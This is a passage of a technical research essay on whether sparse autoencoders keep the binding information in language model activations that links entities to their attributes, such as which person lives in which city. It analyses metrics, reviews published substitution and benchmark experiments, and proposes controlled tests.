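Each pair of features now has its own direction, so $m$ features can require up to $m^2$ directions. With 10,000 features, that would be 100 million directions, a hundred times the number in the largest single-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3.

A bigger dictionary wouldn't solve the problem, because most pairs are too rare to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a latent while "inspiring architecture" is not. Pairs of names and cities are even rarer. If "Bob" and "London" each applied to one token in 100,000, independently, both would apply to one in 10 billion, and the pair would probably never appear in an SAE's 500 million training tokens. These rates are made up, and real names and cities aren't independent. Wattenberg and Viégas expect such rare pairs to include "dark matter",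 their term for features that standard methods can't find.

The $m^2$ count assumes that anything can combine with anything. If $y$ can only be one of a few roles, such as "subject" and "object", the number is much smaller. For a fixed role $r_j$, the product $v_i r_j^\top$ is just a linear function of $v_i$, so outer-product binding with $k$ roles is the same thing as multiplying by $k$ fixed matrices. The dictionary needs $mk$ echo features. Assuming 10,000 items and 20 tags, the possibilities are:

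- **tags added to the content:** 10,020 latents
- **a copy of each item for every tag:** 200,000 latents
- **every pair of items:** 100 million latents

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested the version with few roles on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The sentences use five verbs and 77 occupations, and each occupation can be the subject or the object, which gives 159 word-role pairs. They used an outer-product model of the activations to calculate the weights of an SAE with one latent per pair. This SAE explained 98 to 99% of the variance at the final period in three language models. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same activations did about as well. Their latents also tracked pairs such as "actor as subject", scoring 94 to 98% on a measure of how reliably a latent is more active when its pair is present.

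So an SAE can learn features that distinguish who sees whom, but this test was easy. The SAEs only had to learn one sentence pattern, in which every pair was common. In web text, a feature for "actor as the object of seeing" has to compete with features for everything else a model might summarize at a period.

A very wide dictionary might learn combinations of tags and content even if the model represents them by adding one to the other. Dorrell studies SAEs trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their latents' values. If "London" has a value of 3 and a perpendicular tag has a value of 1, separate latents for them total 4. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation just as well with a value of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can have a latent for every distinct direction in which the data lies. TopK SAEs have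 a similar incentive, since a combined latent takes up one of the k active latents instead of two. Widening a dictionary may therefore replace a general "second pair" latent with "London, second", "Paris, second" and so on, which would work for common cities but not for rare ones.

### Why the average error can hide a lost binding

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is weak evidence of which of these outcomes has occurred. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, binding accounts for 1 of it, and an SAE has an FVU of 10%. The error then has a variance of 10. If the SAE loses a tenth of everything, binding accounts for 0.1 of that 10. But the FVU would be the same if the SAE lost all the binding and 9.1% of everything else.

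The binding error ratio distinguishes the two. Let $P$ be the projection onto the binding subspace, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. Then

$$\text{binding error ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P(x-\hat{x})\|^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\,\|P(x-\bar{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

For the SAE that loses a tenth of everything, the ratio is $(0.1/1)/(10/100) = 1$. For the SAE that loses all the binding, it is $(1/1)/(10/100) = 10$. An SAE that always outputs the average tag has a ratio of 1/FVU, and only an SAE that outputs wrong tags can exceed that.

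The ratio uses the whole reconstruction, so it doesn't require any single latent to point in the binding direction. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that comparing the directions of another subspace connected to model behavior with a dictionary's directions one at a time doesn't test whether the reconstruction recovers that subspace.

The gap between total and partial FVU can be far larger in real SAEs than in this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of many models, huge values at a few tokens make this direction account for most of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, an FVU about 890 times the total.

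Their measurement is a close precedent for the binding error ratio, and it shows a flaw in the ratio as defined above. If one of those Qwen SAEs lost 33% of the binding, the same share it lost of everything else outside the dominant direction, the ratio would be about 890. Removing that direction from the overall FVU brings the ratio to 1. Leaving out each text's first token is sometimes enough. It lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total, so a binding error ratio of 2 for one of those SAEs would not be evidence of a special problem with binding.

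### How one percent of the variance can decide an answer

An attention head reads only certain directions. Suppose the tag is a component of +1 at "London" and −1 at "Paris", which gives it a variance of 1. If the query for Bob multiplies this component by 3 and gives zero weight to the other 99 units of variance, the scores are 3 and −3. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so "London" gets $e^6 \approx 400$ times as much weight as "Paris".

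If the SAE shrinks the tag to 68% of its length, it loses a tenth of the tag's variance, and "London" still gets 98% of the weight. If the SAE loses the tag completely, each city gets half. The FVU could be 10% in both cases. Real heads read more than one direction, so some of the error outside the tag would also affect the scores.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also found that the directions with the most variance were mostly not the most influential. In the language model Mistral, it compared the 128 directions with the most variance to the 128 most correlated between the outputs of a middle layer and a late layer. The two sets overlapped by only 4%.

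Lost tags would also affect researchers who study attention through an SAE's latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the true activation as reconstruction plus error, but calculates attention scores between latents from the reconstruction only. The full expression also has two terms that combine the reconstruction at one token with the error at the other, and one that combines the two errors. If the tags are in the error, the calculation leaves out every term that matches Bob with London.

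### When a small component gets a latent

A TopK SAE has no explicit penalty for active latents, but it allows only $k$ of them per token. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, each active latent reduces the squared error by the square of its value. A tag with squared length 1 that lies along one direction is therefore represented if the weakest latent that would otherwise be active reduces the error by less than 1. If that latent reduces the error by 0.3, for example, the tag's latent replaces it. But if the same tag is spread evenly over five directions, each of the five latents would reduce the error by only 0.2, so none of them is active.

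The dictionary also needs an entry for the tag. An entry that reduces the squared error by 0.7 on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.00007, and an entry for a more common pattern may lower it more. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by using more and more entries to cover a common curved feature, possibly at the expense of rarer features. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee an entry for the tag.

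Delisle and Tan provide evidence that components compete this way. They removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterward, so the SAE no longer had to use latents on it. With the same number of active latents, the error on everything else fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

For SAEs that penalize the latents' values, Dorrell derives conditions for what an optimal dictionary can leave out. With a penalty of $2\lambda$ times the sum of the values, a new latent can lower the loss only if the remaining error on some token is longer than $\lambda$. The new latent's best value is then $\lambda$ less than the error's length, so a tag only slightly longer than $\lambda$ is reconstructed much too weakly.

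Adjusting the existing latents may not help either. An optimal dictionary can leave a signal in the error if the signal still varies widely when any given latent is off. A tag that applies equally to cities, jobs and foods meets this condition, because it still varies when the "London" latent is off. The tag's generality makes it common enough to learn, but also means that no existing latent has to represent it.

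How much binding information survives should also depend on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each design suits concepts arranged in a particular way. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. It can't activate more latents at an attribute in a long list, where the model may store the word, its place in the order and something about its owner. A JumpReLU SAE can, so it should lose less binding information in crowded contexts than a TopK SAE with the same average number of active latents.

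### Ordered tags and new combinations

Dai and colleagues found that order tags lie roughly along a line. According to Hindupur and colleagues, a JumpReLU latent fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the line is straight, a latent can therefore fire for "third or later" but not for "third" alone, and reading the order would require several latents together or their values. If the line curves, a flat boundary can separate a single tag from the rest.

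*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested how five types of SAE represent curves in Llama-3.1-8B, such as those for years and days of the week. The SAEs spread each curve over many more latents than it has dimensions, and individual latents responded to stretches of it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve this geometry, even if no single latent shows it. By analogy, an order tag might survive substitution and still be hard to find among the latents. But the argument requires the SAE to reconstruct the curve itself well. The curves came from sentence templates in which little else varied, whereas an order tag that accounts for 1% of the variance could vanish from a reconstruction that looks good overall.

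New combinations are a harder test, and binding involves them constantly, because a prompt can pair any name with any city. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on simulated data in which some features never occurred together, then tested them on the missing combinations. The SAEs often failed to identify which features were active. A slower method that solves for the latents separately on each input succeeded almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the SAE's, because the SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions.

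This weakens the reply about reused tags. Even if a tag is common, the SAE may learn a direction that mixes the tag with its usual content, and that direction will fit unusual pairings badly. Dorrell found a related problem in an SAE for GPT-2. All 14 million pairs of latents tested satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on the kind of web text used for training, but some pairs violated them on code and on French and German Wikipedia. The artificial lists of boxes and objects in many binding experiments may be just as unfamiliar to an SAE, so poor results on them could overstate how much binding it loses in ordinary text.

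The table gives the predictions for $m$ items and $k$ tags or slots.

| How the model binds | Predicted latents | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one of a few reused tags to the content | About $m + k$, perhaps merged into pairs in wide dictionaries | Little of the binding if the tag is strong enough to get a latent, otherwise nearly all of it |
| Multiplies the content by a different matrix for each slot | Up to $mk$ echo features | Little of the binding with enough latents; with too few, the slot but not the content |
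| Uses tags that are new in every text | None for particular tags; at most a general cover of the subspace | Most of the binding, with a ratio near 1/FVU |
| Multiplies arbitrary pairs of features | Up to $m^2$ in principle, but only the common pairs in practice | The binding of rare pairs |
| Uses tags along a line or curve | Several overlapping latents, each for a range of tags | Small shifts that blur neighboring tags, or the whole tag if its variance is small |

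## Putting reconstructions into language models and measuring tasks

How much binding information a real SAE loses depends on how strong the model's tags are and on what else competes for latents, so it has to be measured rather than derived from theory. The direct test is to run the model on reconstructed activations and ask it where Bob lives. A wrong answer may mean that the binding was lost, but it may also mean that the damaged activations no longer encode that the text mentions London, or that the question asks for a city.

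### Naming a city and picking the right one

Two numbers separate these failures. Let $p_{\text{right}}$ be the probability that the model answers with the right city, and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ the total probability of the other cities in the text. Then

$$\text{naming} = p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{selection} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Naming is the probability that the model gives any listed city, and selection is the probability that it gives the right city, given that it names a listed one. Their product is $p_{\text{right}}$, and only selection requires the binding.

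Here are invented numbers for a text with two people and two cities:

| Activations | Right city | Wrong city | Naming | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reconstructed by SAE A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Reconstructed by SAE B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Guessing between the two cities would give a selection of 0.50. SAE A therefore removes about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, while naming falls only slightly. SAE B leaves the binding intact but often makes the model answer with something that isn't a city in the text.

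The usual measures are the same for both SAEs. Each raises the loss on the answer by 0.47 and leaves the right city as the most likely answer, so accuracy doesn't change.

Research on copying supports the distinction. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that earlier studies established that copying involves both selecting a source and transferring its content. SAE reconstruction could damage either step.

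Selection also has to be averaged over questions about everyone in the text. If the reconstructions make the model favor the last city regardless of the question, selection will be high for the person paired with that city and low for the other. With 20 pairs, chance is 0.05, and it becomes useful to record which wrong cities gain probability, because blurred order tags should shift the answer to neighboring cities, while losing the tags completely should spread the probability more widely.

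### Controls

A fall in selection shows that the SAE did some damage, but not that it damaged binding more than anything else. To test that, researchers need a comparison task that also offers two candidates but requires no binding. For example, they could give the model a text that mentions London but not Rome and compare the probabilities of the two cities. The model only needs to know which city the text mentions to get this right.

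The two tasks should be about equally easy for the original model. Accuracy is a crude way to match them, because a model can be right by a wide or a narrow margin. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are 4 on one task and 1 on another, and an SAE lowers both by 2. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.88 on the first task and from 0.73 to 0.27 on the second, although the SAE did the same damage to both. Matching the tasks on log-odds avoids this problem.

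Researchers should also compare the SAE's errors with random errors of the same size, since a model may be sensitive to any disturbance at a given layer. If the SAE's errors change selection and the random errors don't, the cause is the direction of the SAE's errors.

A further check is to replace the activations with SAE reconstructions at one layer at a time. An SAE that loses binding should hurt task performance most between the layers where the model stores the pairing and those where it uses it, while an SAE that reconstructs poorly in general would hurt performance at many other layers too.

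Finally, the choice of tokens determines which part of the lookup the SAE can disrupt:

| Tokens with reconstructed activations | What the SAE has to keep | Expected effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the text | Each person's tag | Selection falls |
| Cities in the text | Each city's tag, and the city itself | Selection falls if the tag goes; naming falls if the city does |
| Name in the question | Who the question is about | Selection falls, even if the text's bindings are intact |
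| Final token, before the lookup | The pointer to the right city | Selection falls |
| Final token, after the lookup | The retrieved city | Mostly naming falls |

The third row is a reason not to replace only the question's activations. If the SAE reconstructs "Bob" as a generic male name, the model will pick the wrong city because the reconstruction no longer specifies whom the question is about.

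### Telling two names apart by role

The best-documented experiment of this kind uses indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses this task to test SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had already traced the model's solution to 26 attention heads.

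In outline, some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record his name and whether he came first or second. Inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a group of later heads, the name movers, attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

Makelov and colleagues measured the logit difference, the logarithm of $p_{\text{right}}/p_{\text{wrong}}$. This is selection on another scale, since both measures compare only the two names. GPT-2 Small averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, which corresponds to a selection of 0.96. Naming and selection already differ in the unmodified model. GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of the test prompts, but its top prediction is right in only about 91%, so in most of its mistakes the top prediction is some third word.

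**A dictionary built by hand.** To have a standard for the SAEs, they first built dictionaries from labeled prompts. They approximated each activation $a$ as

$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. The vector for the recipient "Mary" is the average activation over prompts in which Mary is the recipient, minus $\bar{a}$, and they computed the other vectors the same way. The order vector has only two versions, one for each order in which the recipient and the giver can first appear.

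Three vectors per activation were enough for the model to do the task well. In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda also swapped single vectors, for instance to change the recipient's name. More than 80% of the time, the model's next word was then the same as when they patched in the true activation.

They also tried giving each name a separate vector for each position, as Wattenberg and Viégas's scheme does for every feature. The simpler dictionary's reconstructions explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the more elaborate dictionary's reconstructions, depending on the type of head and activation. This suggests that the representations of name and order mostly add together in these heads. That arrangement needs the fewest latents, and an SAE could in principle learn it.

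**What the SAEs preserved.** Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on activations from the task's own prompts and another on activations from web text. They replaced the activations of a whole group of heads with reconstructions and calculated how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, deleting the reconstruction and leaving the average activation plus the SAE's error:

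$$a \;\rightarrow\; \bar{a} + (a - \hat{a}).$$

If the error contained nothing useful for the task, this would do as much damage as replacing the activation with the average.

The SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, and those trained on web text did not. The 2024 version is less favorable to the task SAEs, describing their approximation as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the hand-built dictionaries. At almost every location, the task SAEs recovered at least 80% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of replacing the activation with its average. If that replacement reduced the logit difference to zero, 80% recovery would leave a difference of 2.6, and the probability of selecting the correct answer over the alternative would fall only from 0.96 to 0.93.

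The failure of the web-text SAEs matters more in practice, because researchers usually train SAEs on general text. Makelov and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between web text and the task's sentences. But the SAEs were also weak in general. Most recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss on web text, again relative to the average activation, and between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead or almost never active. They were also an older type of SAE that shrinks latents' values. Without a comparison task that doesn't require distinguishing between roles, we can't conclude that reconstruction damages role distinctions the most.

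**How close the task is to binding.** A model could solve the task by counting names, since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, without representing who gave what to whom. But GPT-2 Small's solution partly resembles the lookups in binding tasks, because the name movers' queries contain the giver's position and their keys contain the position of each name. One name mover in layer 10 relies almost entirely on position to distinguish the names, so an SAE on its queries or keys has to preserve something like an order tag.

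Results from the same head suggest that SAEs learn stronger signals at the expense of weaker ones. The head's queries encode both the recipient's and the giver's name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the recipient vectors are slightly longer. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs often found latents for most of the 216 names as recipients, but never for more than 22 as givers. When Makelov and colleagues shortened the recipient vectors, the SAEs found more giver latents. These counts cover only individual latents, so the full reconstruction might still preserve the giver's name. The SAEs typically split the order signal, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

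Editing the model through its SAE latents also worked much better with task SAEs. When Makelov and colleagues changed two latents, TopK SAEs with three active latents per activation worked almost as well as the hand-built dictionaries. With the web-text SAEs, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

Even so, the difficulty isn't specific to telling roles apart, since it also appeared in text about only one child. In a side experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a small model trained on children's stories. Its input described a child who loves, for example, cats and football, and they tried to change the animal or the sport through SAE latents. The SAEs were trained on the model's own training data and explained the variance well, but changing up to eight latents didn't produce the full effect.

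### Standard benchmarks

*Examining Language Model Performance* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) tested SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, replacing one layer at a time and running 1,000 questions from each of two reading benchmarks.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The intact model was right 26.6% of the time. Substituting SAE reconstructions in early layers made little difference, while substituting them in late layers lowered accuracy appreciably. The pattern was reversed on the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and then fills in a missing noun in another sentence. The intact model was right 41.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 0% with reconstructions in early layers, but the model kept about two thirds of its original accuracy with reconstructions in later layers.

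Text length probably explains much of this difference. The SAEs were trained on 128-token passages, and the stories are longer. Reconstruction error and loss also rose sharply beyond the training length on ordinary web text, most of all in the early layers. Twenty sentences such as "Alice lives in Paris." can come close to 128 tokens, so a binding test with long lists could fail for the same reason. Adding filler to the shorter lists, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of text length.

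GPT-2 also differs from LLaMA and Pythia in adding position information to the residual stream, so the SAE has to reconstruct it. In the discussion below the post, Anders agrees that position information probably accounts for most of the earliest SAE's errors but doubts that it explains the errors in later layers.

Neither benchmark distinguishes naming from selection. A model can fail on LAMBADA because it doesn't capture what is happening in the scene, loses a word or mixes up two characters. The difference does show up on some LAMBADA prompts, where substitution made the right word less likely but turned a wrong answer into a right one, because the competing words lost even more probability.

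Anders and Bloom also found that loss did not reliably track accuracy. On LAMBADA, replacing layer 10 or layer 11 activations with reconstructions gave about the same loss, but replacing layer 11 gave worse accuracy. Loss averaged over ordinary text is even less reliable, since few tokens depend on a choice between bound candidates. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *SAEBench* that most earlier SAE evaluations used proxy measures "with unclear practical relevance".

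### Replacing several layers at once

If SAEs fully account for a model's computation, the model should also work when their reconstructions replace its activations at many layers in the same run. This test is harder to pass because later SAEs receive activations that earlier ones have already distorted.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) first fit a linear map, with a constant term, that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. They then train the later layer's SAE only on the part of the activations that the map doesn't predict. To reconstruct the later activations, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

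Replacing layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B with SAEs that had 320 active latents per token raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. If these figures are in natural-log units, the correct next token kept about 87% of its original probability, on geometric average.

That figure comes from a favorable setup in which every SAE receives clean activations from an unmodified run. With ordinary SAEs, this setup would test only the last replacement, because the SAE at layer 18 would overwrite the whole residual stream with a reconstruction of clean activations, erasing the effects of the earlier SAEs. In ReSAE, the earlier errors still reach layer 18 through the linear maps. But the clean activations come from a run in which attention worked normally, so the model may already have looked up Bob's city by layer 18.

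The results are much worse when each SAE receives the output of a run that earlier SAEs have already changed. Poduval and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B with sets of four to seven layers:

| Setup | Rise in loss, ReSAE | Rise in loss, ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activations for each SAE | 0.026–0.058 | Higher at every layer spacing |
| Replacements in sequence | 0.743–1.093 | 1.591–2.371 |

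In natural-log units, a rise in loss of 0.743 leaves the correct token with 48% of its original probability, and a rise of 2.371 leaves it with 9%. A model this damaged probably does worse on many kinds of questions, so a drop in attribute retrieval would be weak evidence about binding unless a matched task dropped less.

Tests of single layers can't predict exactly what happens when SAEs replace many layers together, because the damage from each layer doesn't simply add up. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing all four layers with ordinary SAEs raised the loss by less than the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. For binding, one possible reason is that a second SAE can't remove a tag that the first has already removed.

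ReSAE also illustrates that explained variance can be a poor predictor of a model's performance. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but with clean activations it gave a lower loss at every sparsity level.

ReSAE's effect on binding is harder to predict. If the model writes a tag at layer 6 and carries it forward, the linear map can predict it at layer 12, so training doesn't push the SAE there to learn it. The tag then survives only if the SAE at layer 6 captured it. A tag that first appears between the two layers would be more likely to survive than in an ordinary SAE, because less information from earlier layers competes with it. Poduval and colleagues' tests included classifying text from a few latents and removing unwanted concepts, but no binding task.

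### Replacement models with frozen attention

Some researchers trace a model's computation by replacing parts of the model with sparse dictionaries while freezing the attention patterns. They first run the original model and save how strongly each attention head attends to each token. The replacement model then reuses these attention weights instead of calculating its own.

Freezing attention makes the computation easier to analyze, but it also solves much of the binding task for the replacement model. Suppose a head at the end of the question gives "London" 98% of its attention in the original run, and an SAE then deletes every tag. If the head recalculated its attention, each city might get about half. With frozen attention, the head still takes 98% of its input from "London", so the reconstruction has to preserve the city's name but not whose city it is.

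A replacement model of this kind could therefore have nearly perfect selection even if its dictionaries contain no binding information. Explanations built from it can show which city the head copied and how that affected the answer, but not why the head attended to that city, because that information is in the saved weights.

Freezing attention can still be useful as a control. Researchers could run the model on reconstructions twice, once with saved attention weights and once with recalculated ones. If selection is 0.97 with the saved weights and 0.60 with the recalculated ones, the SAE has damaged the queries or keys that find the right city. If selection is poor both times, the SAE has probably damaged the information that the heads copy. In a model with two lookbacks, like the one Prakash and colleagues studied, that information includes order tags as well as the final word.

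### How close existing tests come to entity tracking

No published study appears to have tested entity tracking in a large language model running on SAE reconstructions and measured naming and selection separately. The clearest direct result comes from a small transformer that kept its full accuracy on reconstructions, but that model learned only made-up facts in a fixed format.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, come close to testing binding with Gemma-2-2B. One of their tasks gives the model a rule about invented categories, such as every "storpist" is a "stopin", and the model later has to apply it to a new individual. Because the words are invented, the model can't have learned the pairing in training. Another task repeats a random sequence of words, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time.

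They looked for latents in layer 12 that were active at the final token on at least 90% of a task's prompts. They then removed these latents and measured accuracy on questions that the intact model answers correctly. For comparison, they removed equally large sets of other latents with similar activity:

| Task and SAE | Latents removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with other latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
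| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copying, Matryoshka | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8% |
| Invented categories, TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Invented categories, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

(A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.) The latents contain something the model needs for these tasks. But Hoang and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back after removing the latents, so the model could still use any binding information in the error. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reconstruction would have been enough by itself.

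It is also unclear whether the removed latents encode the bindings. If a latent is active on nearly every prompt, the fact that it is active can't show which of several pairs the question is about, although its activation value might. The latent could instead signal that the model should continue a pattern from the prompt. Removing it might then reduce naming without changing selection, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between effects on naming and effects on selection.

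The SAEs needed for a direct test are already available. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. It presents them as tools for steering models, analyzing benchmarks, preparing data and improving training. *Gemma Scope* covers the Gemma 2 family, including gemma-2-2b-it, the model in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues located the relevant tokens and layers most precisely.

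A first experiment could pad their lists of 3 to 20 groups to equal length and replace gemma-2-2b-it's residual stream with SAE reconstructions at those tokens and layers. Researchers would first have to check that the SAEs work on this model, because most of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs were trained on base models without instruction tuning. The results would suggest that the SAE loses binding in particular if selection fell well below its original level while naming and a matched task without binding did not, and if random errors of the same size did no comparable harm. Damage only on long lists would suggest that the reconstructions blur order tags or lose names.

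## Whether single dictionary features stand for bindings in trained models

A substitution test uses all of an SAE's latents together, so a model can pass it even if the binding can't be found in any single latent. But people who use SAEs to monitor a model need a latent, or a small set of latents, that changes when the pairing changes.

In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", a latent for "second pair" could link Bob to London if it's active at both "Bob" and "London", since a reader could then match the two. A latent for "Bob's city" would work too, but the SAE would need one for every name. A latent for "London" or "lives in" isn't enough, because either would be active whoever lived in London.

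### Latents for positions and pointers

The clearest position latents come from GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the combined outputs of all the attention heads in a layer. They applied the SAEs to the indirect object identification task, where, for example, "John" occurs twice and the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about the repeated name's position, but had not determined exactly what it encodes.

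Kissane and colleagues removed the latents in layer 5 one at a time at the second "John" and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Hundreds of latents were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. All three respond to repeated words. Two seem to indicate that the word first appeared before an "and", and the third seems to indicate that it first appeared after one.

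They checked this interpretation without using the SAE. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a prompt that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs. When the other prompt differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

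Like binding tags, these latents are abstract, because the same ones work for any name. But they depend on the word "and". The sentences about Alice and Bob don't contain it, so the latents would probably stay inactive there, and they're a poor substitute for the more general order tags that Dai and colleagues found. They may also be unusually clean, since Makelov and colleagues' SAEs split the order signal in the same task into many latents with no clear meaning.

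Kissane and colleagues tested separately whether the reconstructions preserve the model's behavior. Substituting them at any single layer from 1 to 6 left the logit difference about the same. At layers 7 and 8, where heads move the position signal to the end of the sentence, the difference fell noticeably. At layers 9 to 11 it rose, but the model's overall predictions changed so much that the SAEs were probably breaking something. One explanation they suggest is that the middle layers use general features such as "this word is a repeat", while the late layers need a rarer feature for each name, such as "Mary comes next".

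*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests position signals in larger models as part of a broader evaluation. It includes multiple-choice questions with four labeled options. The simplest questions state that a box is brown, list four colors and ask for the box's color, so the model has to find the label that goes with "brown". Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first works out the answer's position in the list, such as "fourth", and then uses that position to retrieve the label. The position is a pointer, much like the order tags in Prakash and colleagues' lookbacks, and the label is content.

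The experiment distinguishes the pointer from the label by using pairs of questions with different labels and different answer positions. Suppose the right option is fourth in the first question and second in the second question. A method selects part of the activation from the run on the second question and copies that part into the run on the first. The model should then give the label of the first question's second option if the part contains the pointer, or the label of the second question's right option if it contains the label.

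The benchmark compares several ways of selecting the part to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to learn a subspace for the variable. The other methods learn which of a fixed set of components to copy: the activation's own dimensions (neurons), its principal components, or the latents of publicly available SAEs. The table shows how often the model gave the expected answer on grade-school science questions, in percent, at each method's best layer:

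| Method | Label, Gemma-2-2B | Position, Gemma-2-2B | Label, Llama-3.1-8B | Position, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 88 | 99 | 84 |
| Neurons | 99 | 80 | 100 | 82 |
| Principal components | 98 | 81 | 100 | 83 |
| SAE latents | 89 | 70 | 94 | 67 |

Every method scores lower on the position than on the label, so the SAEs' low position scores don't by themselves indicate a special problem with pointers. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is more informative. In Gemma, the latents score 10 points below the neurons on both variables. In Llama, they score 6 points lower on the label and 15 lower on the position, although the neurons' score of 100 on the label leaves little room to compare. Averaged over layers, the gaps in Llama are 11 points on the label and 14 on the position. These results suggest that SAEs have at most a little extra trouble with the pointer.

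The difference appears larger on the simpler color questions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) lists the benchmark's scores for the position in these questions alongside its scores for the country, continent and language of cities. On the position, SAE latents score 65% in Gemma and 66% in Llama, 17 and 9 points behind neurons. On the city facts, they are only about 2 and 6 points behind on average. But the benchmark has 110 training examples for the color questions and 100,000 for the cities. With so few examples, it may simply be harder to find the right latents among many thousands than the right neurons among a few thousand.

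The same paper gives more direct evidence of where the pointer is. Its own method divides activation space into regions, each with a center and ten directions in which activations vary around it. When the method could use only the centers, its scores on city facts in Gemma hardly changed, but its score on the pointer fell from 80% to 39%. The pointer therefore seems to consist largely of small differences between activations in the same region. We would expect this if the model adds a small tag to a larger content vector, and in that case, theory predicts that a sparse dictionary may leave the tag out.

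Later methods have located the benchmark's variables better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team made large gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. Fixed directions of the kind an SAE learns may therefore not be the best description of a pointer.

### Attributes and relations without their owners

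The city facts come from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A successful intervention might make a model answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still answer "French" when asked its language. The usual score averages how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an intervention that does nothing gets about 0.5.

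Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report recent scores for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE type | 16,384 latents, about 80 active | 16,384 latents, about 160 active | 65,536 latents, about 80 active | 65,536 latents, about 160 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.484 | 0.521 | 0.573 (107 active) | 0.580 (220 active) |
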